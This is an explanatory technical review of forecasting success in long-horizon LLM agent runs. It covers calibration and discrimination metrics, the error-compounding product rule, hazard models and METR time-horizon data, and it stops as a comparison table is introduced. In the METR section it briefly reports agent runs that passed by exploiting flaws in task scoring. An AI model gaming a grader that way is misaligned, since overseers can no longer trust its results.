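# Predicting long-horizon agent task success from step-level self-assessment

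## What a run of an agent is and how a forecast of its success is scored

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works towards a goal by taking actions such as searching files, calling tools or running commands. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. A long task can take hundreds of actions, and one mistake can spoil the result. People who delegate work to agents would like to know early whether an attempt will succeed, because a failed attempt wastes time and computation and may do damage before anyone notices. The agent itself is one possible source of this forecast, since it can estimate its own chances of success at every step. The field is young. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 120 papers and found almost no work on agents from before 2024.

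### Steps, history and outcome

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a calendar program that crashes on 29 February. The agent searches the code for date handling and gets back a list of files. It opens one, edits a function and runs the program's tests. Two tests fail. The agent reads the error messages, changes its edit and runs the tests again. This time they pass, and the agent submits the patch. A grader then runs further tests that the agent never saw, and the patch passes or fails.

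A step is one action and its result, and the result that the agent reads is called an observation. A run is the complete attempt, from the request to the submitted patch; papers also call it a trajectory, a rollout or an episode. The history $h_t$ is everything the agent has read and done up to step $t$. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The criteria for success depend on the benchmark, the standard set of tasks on which researchers test agents. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026), for example, uses tool-use benchmarks in which graders check the state the agent left behind, its replies or whether it took certain required actions.

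### The step, the run and the average

Just after the agent's first edit to the calendar program, the success of that step, the run's chance of success and the agent's overall success rate can differ widely. The edit is wrong, so the step has failed. The run may still have a 70% chance of success, because the tests are about to expose the mistake. The agent may solve only 40% of the tasks in the benchmark that includes this one.

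A forecast estimates the chance that a run will succeed, given its history so far. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, write this chance as $q_t = P(Y=1 \mid h_t)$ and interpret it as how often the same agent would succeed if it continued many times from the run's state at step $t$. A stronger agent would have a higher $q_t$ from the same history. $q_t$ is also distinct from the probability the agent reports, which may be badly off.

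The probability $q_t$ can fall after a harmful action and rise after a useful discovery. But if finished runs keep their final 0 or 1, the average of $q_t$ over all runs equals the overall success rate at every step. So if an agent's stated confidence climbs steadily in run after run, whatever the outcome, some of those confidence values must be wrong.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent's average success rate on a benchmark doesn't show how predictable its failures are. Two agents could both succeed half the time. If one always solves the same half of the tasks and fails the rest, a good forecaster could predict the result of every run before it starts. If the other has an even chance on every task, the task description can't help anyone tell which of its runs will succeed.

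### Why a step often has no right answer

An agent's actions are harder to mark as right or wrong than the lines of a mathematical derivation, each of which either follows from the previous ones or doesn't. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao et al., 2025) gives two examples from web browsing. In one, an agent clicks the wrong button, lands on the wrong page and returns with the back button, so it loses one step. In the other, an agent has to post a comment and leaves the page to log in, which takes it away from its target but is necessary. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) calls local correctness ill-defined for long tasks, since many paths lead to the goal and several actions may be right at any one point.

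According to Lin and colleagues, researchers who need step labels can choose between two conventions. Under the first, a step is correct if it achieved its local goal, for example if the search returned the date-handling file. This is fairly easy to observe, but a step can achieve its local goal and still leave the run unable to succeed. Under the second, a step is correct if the run can still succeed after it. This ties the label to the outcome, but nobody can observe it while the run is under way, and estimating it poses the same problem as forecasting the run's success.

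A common way to approximate the latter convention, which Xi and colleagues describe, is to restart the agent several times from just after the step and mark the step correct if any restart succeeds. The result then depends on the number of restarts. If the agent has a one-in-ten chance of success from that point, the step has a 10% chance of being marked correct with one restart and about a 65% chance with ten.

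Xi and colleagues prefer to grade a step on both the chance of success after it ("promise") and how much the step changed that chance ("progress"). If the chance was 60% before an edit and 35% after it, the edit has a promise of 35% and a progress of minus 25 points. This grading doesn't require deciding whether the edit was correct. Hathidara instead labels every step with the outcome of its run. This is crude for a single step, because a sound step in a failed run is labeled 0, but the average of these labels over many runs that share a history is exactly $q_t$.

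### Four sources of self-assessment

Stated confidence is the probability of success that the agent gives when prompted. Token probabilities are the probabilities that the model assigned to each word or word fragment in its actions. Researchers combine them into a score for the step or the run. Agreement among repeated runs is the extent to which several attempts at the same task involve the same actions or reach the same result. Internal activations are the numbers the network computes as it runs. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict success or failure from them.

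Stated confidence needs only text and little extra computation, so it works with commercial models that users reach only through an interface. Agreement also needs only text, but five runs take five times as much computation as one. It can also mislead, since an agent that makes the same mistake every time agrees with itself perfectly. Token probabilities take little extra computation where the provider reveals them, but somebody has to decide how to combine dozens of steps into one number. Bouchard and Chauhan tried the average over steps, the lowest step, the first step and the last step, and found that the choice strongly affected how well the score worked.

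Probes need access to the network, so most of the evidence on them comes from open models. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters can predict, within the first few rounds of a run, that it will fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) applies probes before the model begins to answer.

Bouchard and Chauhan compared token probabilities, agreement and the model's own judgement of its run on five models, including gpt-4o-mini, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. Agreement often performed best, but no kind of signal was reliable across all the models and tasks.

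### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies: of all the runs to which it gives 80%, about 80% succeed. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the runs:

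$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ runs fall into bin $b$, $\bar{c}_b$ is their average forecast and $\bar{y}_b$ the share that succeeded. Zero is perfect.

Discrimination is the ability to give successful runs higher forecasts than failed ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this ability. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) explains AUROC for agents as the chance that a randomly chosen successful run had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed run. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

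The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast $c_i$ and the outcome $Y_i$, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - Y_i)^2$, and lower is better. It is a "strictly proper" scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average only by reporting the true probability. This is because, if the true probability is $p$ and the forecast is $c$, the expected score is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is smallest at $c = p$.

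An example with ten runs shows how the measures can differ. Four of the runs succeed, so the base rate, the share of runs that succeed, is 40%. Three imaginary agents forecast the same ten outcomes.

| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for every run | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% for the four successes, 85% for the six failures | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 60% for five runs (three succeed), 20% for the other five (one succeeds) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

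The agent that always states 40% is perfectly calibrated, since all ten forecasts land in one bin and 40% of the runs in that bin succeed. But its forecasts are useless for choosing which runs to check. There are 24 ways to pair a success with a failure, and every pair is a tie that counts as half, so AUROC is 12/24, or 0.5. The overconfident agent ranks every pair correctly but gets the worst Brier score of the three, because it gave 85% to six runs that failed. Someone who knew this agent's habits could read its 85% as "will fail", but no relabelling of a constant 40% can distinguish successes from failures.

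Lin and colleagues recount a standard decomposition of the Brier score, which applies to the scores in the table. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating runs with different success rates ("resolution"), plus a term that depends only on the base rate. With a base rate of 0.4, that last term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The constant forecaster scores the full 0.24, while resolution lowers the score of the agent that says 60% or 20% by 0.04. A Brier score therefore means little without the base rate beside it. On tasks where only one run in ten succeeds, an agent that always states 10% scores 0.09, which looks excellent even though the forecast uses no information about any particular run.

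One weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Hathidara uses ten bins of equal width. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which method comes out best. Lin and colleagues also want calibration at each point of a run separately, because when all the steps are pooled, too little confidence early on can cancel too much confidence later.

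AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it stays the same if an agent halves every probability it states. Raghu and colleagues object to relying on AUROC alone because a decision to hand a run over to a human usually depends on the probability itself. When the runs come from many tasks, knowing which tasks are hard is enough for a high AUROC, so Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, also compare successful and failed runs of the same task.

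Calibration can improve without discrimination improving. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked each for its confidence after it finished a task. The recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, a customer service simulation, but not on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. On GAIA, some of the newest models had worse discrimination than older ones.

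### From knowing an answer to finishing a task

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, posed the original question about single answers, which was whether a language model can tell what it knows. They measured two probabilities in models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

To measure P(True), the researchers had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". Without examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. With twenty worked examples, they became reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped further on short questions, but less on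 code and mathematics.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is estimated before the model answers. The team drew 30 answers to each trivia question, counted how many were correct, and trained an extra output of the network to predict that share from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.86 and was very well calibrated. On other kinds of task, the same predictor reached an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on a story-completion test, where it gave uniformly low probabilities. P(IK) also rose when the prompt contained a relevant source text or a useful hint. A forecast about an agent's run must respond in the same way to information that arrives during the run.

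A model that predicts its own success may only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own performance slightly better than the other's. The same doubt applies to later work on agents.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended the question from answers to runs. Their P(IS), "probability that I succeed", is the chance that an agent built on a given model will complete a given task, given the information available at the time of the estimate. That information may be the task description alone, a half-finished run or a completed patch, and the team collected estimates before, during and after coding runs. The "I" is a little loose, because the estimate comes from a fresh agent that shares the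 working agent's underlying model but has its own instructions and often sees different evidence. Whether an agent can fix a bug through a series of edits, commands and test runs also depends on how the code and tools respond, so it can't be judged from memory alone, as a person can judge whether they know the capital of France.

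## Multiplying step success rates, and why the product can mislead

The simplest way to forecast a whole run is to multiply the success rates of its steps. Suppose a run has $n$ steps, each step fails with probability $e$, and one failed step ruins the run. The first step succeeds with probability $1-e$. If its result has no bearing on the next step, the first two steps both succeed with probability $(1-e)^2$, and extending the calculation to the last step gives

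$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of success over 100 steps is 37%. It drops below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. To succeed at least half the time over 1,000 steps, an agent needs an error rate of at most about 0.07%. When $e$ is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on $en$, the expected number of errors, so an agent that halves its error rate can take twice as many steps with the same chance of success.

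### The three assumptions

The formula assumes that all steps have the same error rate, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never recovers from an error.

Unequal error rates make little difference in a run of fixed length. Suppose that ten of the 100 steps each have a 10% error rate and the other 90 never fail. The average error rate is still 1%, and the chance of success is 35% instead of 37%. Unequal rates matter more when the length changes. A 200-step run with the same ten risky steps still succeeds 35% of the time, whereas the formula with a 1% error rate gives 13%.

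Independence means that knowing the result of one step doesn't help predict the result of another. This is unlikely to hold for an agent, because each step builds on its earlier work and all the steps of a run belong to the same task, which may be easy or hard.

The assumption of no recovery fails for any agent that tests and repairs its work, like the coding agent that broke two tests in the calendar program and then fixed its edit. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for a ten-step task in which a checker inspects each step. Without checks, a 95% step success rate gives about a 60% chance of finishing the task. If checks led to the repair of half the errors and never damaged correct work, the step rate would rise to 97.5% and the chance of finishing to 78%.

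### The argument that language models are doomed

The formula became well known as an argument against language models in general. Most of these models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, each based on the text before it. Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, called such models "doomed" in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). He let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks exponentially with length. He described this on a slide as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

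*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that the argument needs the strong assumption that errors are independent. The interviewer, podcaster Lex Fridman, asked whether a model's training might pull its text back towards the truth.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but doubts that it describes the systems people use, particularly those that check their output with a tool such as a proof checker. Miranda proposes measuring how success falls with length, then testing whether $(1-e)^n$ fits the curve better than a model in which the system can stray from a correct path and return to it. If the recovery model fits better, the argument is wrong about the system even though its algebra is valid.

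*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) instead objects to the assumption of equal error rates. It argues that a small share of "key tokens" determines whether a long text is coherent, while grammar and context constrain the rest so tightly that their error rate approaches zero. As the example with ten risky steps shows, this objection works only if key tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. If a proof of twice the length has twice as many key tokens, its chance of being correct still falls exponentially with length.

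LeCun's definition of $e$ also weakens the point about recovery. By definition, a text that has left the set of correct answers can't return. If a model writes a false sentence and corrects it two lines later, and the reader accepts the corrected answer, the text never left the set. So $e$ covers only fatal errors, and recovery is a reason to think $e$ is small. Whether success must fall exponentially depends on whether the rate of fatal errors stays above some fixed level as the text grows, and the algebra doesn't determine that.

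The formula can also poorly explain a failure that has nothing to do with length. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, T5-small and GPT-2, to solve puzzles one move at a time. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs and $N$ disks take at least $2^N-1$ moves. They use the formula, with a small error rate, to explain why T5 solved the puzzle with one disk but not with two or more. That explanation would be plausible for ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, but two disks take only three. Even with a 5% error rate per move, a model would complete all three 86% of the time. T5 more likely never learned how to move two disks.

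### The exact chain rule

Multiplication gives the right answer if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds after a clean history, meaning one in which every earlier step succeeded. The hazard $\lambda_t$ is the chance that step $t$ fails after a clean history. If a run succeeds exactly when all its steps succeed, its chance of success $R$ over $T$ steps is

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-\lambda_t)$$

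This is the chain rule of probability, and Lin and colleagues stress that it is exact however strongly the steps depend on one another.

An invented example shows how a hazard differs from an ordinary error rate. Imagine 1,000 runs of two steps each. Step 1 succeeds in 900 of them. Step 2 succeeds in 855 of those 900 runs, and in only 20 of the 100 runs where step 1 failed. Step 2's overall success rate is therefore 87.5%, and multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.9 × 0.875, or about 79%. But both steps succeeded in 855 of the 1,000 runs, so the true figure is 85.5%. The hazard at step 2, which is its failure rate in runs where step 1 succeeded, is 5%, and 0.9 × 0.95 gives the correct 85.5%. The first estimate is too low because step 2's overall rate includes runs that had already failed.

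If the hazard is constant, the chance of success over $n$ steps is $(1-e)^n$, which declines exponentially. The half-life model of agent performance also assumes a constant hazard. If the hazard falls as the task goes on, success can decline much more slowly. For example, a hazard of $1/(t+99)$ at step $t$ starts at 1% and gives a 9% chance of success over 1,000 steps, compared with 0.004% for a constant 1% hazard.

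The exact rule is hard to apply because only clean runs provide evidence about the hazard, and they become scarce. With a constant hazard of 5%, about 77 of 1,000 runs are still clean after 50 steps. An estimate of the hazard at step 51 would be based on those 77 runs, about four of which would fail at that step.

### Two steps and one coin

A forecaster can know the exact success rate of every step and still misestimate the chance that the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step agent and a fair coin. In one version, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. In the other, step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in both versions, so an agent that states 50% confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated. The product of its confidences is 25%, but the true chance that both steps succeed is 50% in the first version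 and zero in the second.

| How the steps are related | Product of step rates | Hazard at step 2 | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed on heads | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each has its own coin | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One succeeds on heads, the other on tails | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The result holds when step labels record whether each step met its local goal. Under the other convention, a step is correct only if the run can still succeed after it, and this changes the version with opposite results. A head no longer makes step 1 a success, because it guarantees that step 2 will fail. Step 1 therefore never succeeds, and 50% confidence in it is wrong. The paradox disappears, but only because each step label now depends on the outcome of the whole run.

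For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a single number accounts for the whole difference between the product and the truth. This is the correlation $\rho$ between the two results, which is 1 if they always match in the coin example and −1 if they are always opposite:

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, multiplying the rates gives an 81% chance that both succeed. A correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes raises the true chance to 83.7%, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 90%.

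No such formula exists for longer runs, since correlations between pairs of steps don't determine how often all the steps succeed together. But the step rates do set limits. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that a run's chance of success can't exceed the success rate of its weakest step or fall below 1 minus the sum of the error rates. For ten steps with a 1% error rate each, the limits are 90% and 99%, and the product is 90.4%, so the product is close to the worst case when a run is short and errors are rare. For 100 such steps, the limits are 0% and 99%, so the step rates alone barely narrow down the run's chance of success. At the lower limit, every run has exactly one failed step, and at the upper limit, all the failures occur together in one run out of 100.

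Lin and colleagues also derive a limit on the product's error. For each step after the first, they take the difference between its success rate after a clean history and its overall success rate. The error can't exceed the sum of these differences. Each difference grows with the correlation between the step's success and a clean history. It also grows as clean histories become rarer, because the overall rate then comes mostly from runs that have already gone wrong, so the limit is weaker in long runs. In an example with 20 steps and a 10% hazard at each, a correlation of about 0.13 is enough to push the sum above 1, which makes the limit uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

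### How much steps depend on each other in practice

Lin and colleagues found no direct measurements of this dependence in the papers they surveyed, so they made their own and published them in August 2026. They ran two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores within 50 steps. ALFWorld includes a planner that works out the remaining steps to the goal from any state. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't make the planner's remaining plan longer.

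The product underestimated how often Qwen's histories stayed clean, meaning free of bad steps. Over 20 steps, multiplying the step rates gave 49.0%, while the actual share of clean histories was 62.2%. Over 50 steps, the product was 13.9% and the actual share was 27.4%, almost twice as high. These figures don't measure how often Qwen completed its chores, because an agent can take a bad step and still finish. The theoretical limit on the product's error was an informative 23 percentage points at 20 steps, but it grew to 76 points at 50 steps.

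Some of this dependence comes from the tasks. Easy games have many successful steps and hard games have many failures, so successes go together even if no step affects another. To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues ran each game several times and measured the correlation between a step's success and a clean history among runs of the same game. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.079 with all games pooled and 0.035 within games. The result also depended heavily on what counted as a correct step:

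| A step is correct if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| it doesn't lengthen the remaining plan | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| the action is allowed in the current state | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| it shortens the remaining plan | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The correlation of 0.021 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Llama's steps met that lenient standard 96% of the time, so there were few failures from which to measure a correlation. The two stricter standards gave clearly positive correlations in both models.

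A companion experiment removed most of the ways one step could affect another. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions, either mathematical word problems or trivia, and had it answer each chain in one shared context or each question in a separate one. Each of the four conditions had 150 chains. Errors were essentially uncorrelated in three of them. The correlation was 0.089 for word problems in a shared context, where the model got all four answers right in 42.0% of chains, compared with the 37.2% predicted by multiplying the step success rates. This result is weak evidence, because the confidence interval only just excluded zero and the researchers did not correct for testing four conditions.

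In the same condition, multiplying the model's stated confidence in each answer gave 84%. The model's overconfidence about single answers caused far more error than dependence between answers did.

### Which way correlation pushes

Positive correlation between steps raised the chance of a clean run in both experiments, as the two-step formula predicts. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Beyond pass@1*. They tested ten open models, including DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, on 396 tasks, and report that success falls faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. They attribute this to positive correlation between errors, because "a confused agent tends to stay confused".

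They support this with an upper limit on the chance that all $T$ steps succeed. If $e$ is the error rate and $\rho e^2$ is the covariance between failures at any two steps, the limit is

$$\exp\left(-eT - \frac{\rho e^2\,T(T-1)}{2}\right)$$

The coin example contradicts this upper limit. When both steps succeed on heads, $e$ is 0.5, $T$ is 2, and the covariance between failures is 0.25, so $\rho$ is 1. The limit is then $\exp(-1.25)$, or about 0.29, but both steps succeed half the time. The limit also fails when the error rate is low. If 100 steps each have a 1% error rate and all the failures occur in the same run out of every 100, the true chance of success is 99%, while the supposed upper limit is practically zero.

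The derivation goes wrong in its last step. Khanal and colleagues show correctly that positive correlation makes the number of errors vary more from run to run. They infer that error-free runs become rarer, but if the average number of errors is fixed, error-free runs become more common. For example, 100 runs of 100 steps with a 1% error rate contain about 100 errors. If the errors are independent, about 37 runs are error-free. If the errors come in bursts of five, there are only about 20 bursts, so about 82 runs are error-free.

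The chain rule gives a more general condition: if each step is at least as likely to succeed when all earlier steps have succeeded as it is overall, the true chance of task success is at least as high as the product of the overall step success rates. This is because the true chance is the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded.

The mistaken intuition may come from engineering, where correlated failures are usually bad news. A two-engine aircraft is safe because its engines rarely fail together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives a theorem that covers both cases. Positive dependence raises the risk of failure when a system fails only if all its parts fail, like the aircraft, and lowers it when a system fails if any part fails, like a run that can't survive a single error.

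Confusion after an error also can't explain the gap that Khanal and colleagues report. If any error is fatal, nothing after the first error can change the outcome. For example, suppose two agents attempt a ten-step task, and each has a 1% chance of error at every step until its first mistake. After that, one keeps the same error rate and the other fails every remaining step. Both succeed in 90% of their runs, but multiplying the second agent's overall step success rates gives 58%, which is too low. Confusion does lower success when an agent could otherwise have repaired its error, but $(1-e)^n$ is then the wrong baseline because it already counts every run with an error as a failure.

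### What short tasks leave out

If correlation can't produce the gap, it must have another cause. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Khanal and colleagues treated each long task as four short ones in a row, so they predicted a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, but the model achieved 22.2%. For Mistral Nemo, they treated each medium task as two short ones and predicted 28.6%, but it achieved 12.1%.

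These predictions depend on guesses about how many short tasks a long one is equivalent to. If the number was 5.4 instead of four, independent errors would account for Qwen's result exactly. The guesses could easily be off by that much, because Khanal and colleagues sorted tasks by how long they take people, with short tasks taking up to five minutes and long ones taking between 30 minutes and two hours.

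The pattern also doesn't hold across the ten models. If we apply the same rule to the published success rates, six models score below the prediction on medium tasks, but eight score above it on long tasks. Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model, succeeded on 62.6% of long tasks against a prediction of 29.5%. So the study gives no consistent evidence that success falls faster than the product of short-task rates.

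Khanal and colleagues also point to runs that ended before the agent had completed the first part of its task. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. They interpret this as a sign of correlated errors. A simpler explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the beginning, so a step success rate measured on short tasks would not apply to them.

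Still, it may be right to distrust forecasts built from short tasks. Late in a long run, an agent has more to keep track of, so the hazard may be higher than short tasks would reveal. If the hazard is 1% for 50 steps and 2% for the next 50, the chance of success is 22%, not the 37% that the early rate would give. The forecast fails here because error rates are unequal, even if errors are uncorrelated.

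When errors aren't fatal, an agent's mistakes may also make later ones more likely, an effect known as self-conditioning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Failed edits are more common in difficult code, so the drop doesn't prove that earlier failures caused later ones. Short runs contain few errors, so they provide little evidence about how an agent performs after making one.

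Step success rates measured on short tasks may overestimate the chance that a long run succeeds, because they leave out whatever gets harder later in the run. Rates averaged over complete long runs may underestimate the chance of a run with no errors, because they include steps the agent took after it had already gone wrong.

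## How success falls with task length in time-horizon measurements

Comparing success rates on tasks of very different lengths can show whether the hazard rises or falls with length. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published such data for software tasks that take people from a second to more than 20 hours. It summarises each model's results as a time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%.

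### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

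An agent then attempts each task in about six independent runs. METR looks for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, corrects their scores, and counts every run as a pass or a fail.

The last stage is to fit a curve to all of a model's results. Alexander Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives a formula that is equivalent to

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

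Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $H$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. Plotted against the logarithm of $t$, the probability of success is a logistic curve, shaped like a falling S. The fitted $H$ and $\beta$ are the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The 80% horizon is $H \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if $\beta$ is 1 and about a tenth if $\beta$ is 0.6.

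Since only two numbers describe the whole curve, results on very hard tasks affect the estimate for much easier ones. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when it does better on tasks it usually fails, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

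### From one hour to 27 hours

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, based on 170 tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes (Toby Ord, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, 2025). The leading models' horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, at almost exactly the same pace for both success rates. The later conference version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reports a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

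In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. Their horizons changed even though the models hadn't:

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
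| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

METR's revision mostly lowered the time-horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The revision also increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

The leading models soon outgrew this collection too. In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She explains that the benchmark was nearly saturated, which makes it hard to tell strong models apart. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

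For its November 2026 update, METR used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The debate about the shape of the curve relating success to task length has so far relied on the two earlier task collections.

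### A half-life for agents

Ord proposed a curve with one parameter instead of two:

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{\,t/H}$$

This curve describes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. $H$ is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is the product rule again, with minutes of human work in place of steps.

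The formula gives a horizon for any success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32 of $H$, the 90% horizon is 0.15 and the 99% horizon is 0.014. For an agent with an $H$ of 27 hours, these are nearly nine hours, about four hours and about 23 minutes.

Ord plotted this curve over METR's published success rates for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that it fit about as well overall as METR's own curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. The measured horizon was 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

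Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, where failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The curve can't support the point about recovery. An agent that makes one serious mistake every ten hours and repairs none has the same constant hazard, and so the same half-life, as an agent that makes one every hour and promptly repairs nine out of ten.

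People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. The human data also combine people of different abilities, which could produce the same slow decline.

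### Hazards that fall with length

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients last. It adds one parameter, $k$, to the half-life formula:

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.5^{\,(t/H)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If $k$ is above 1, the hazard rises with length, as it does for a machine that wears out. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls with length, and at $k = 0.6$ each doubling of length lowers it by about a quarter.

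Hamilton found a $k$ below 1 for every model, ranging from about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models, and a $k$ of about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result in February 2026 and gave up the constant hazard as the best description. Ord was persuaded because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord describes the values as clustered around 0.6, with little change as models improved over the years. Models improved through a lower hazard at every task length, while the shape of the curve stayed much the same.

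The table compares the two survival curves with METR's logistic curve at $\beta = 1$, the value that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons imply. The last column assumes a 50% horizon of ten hours.

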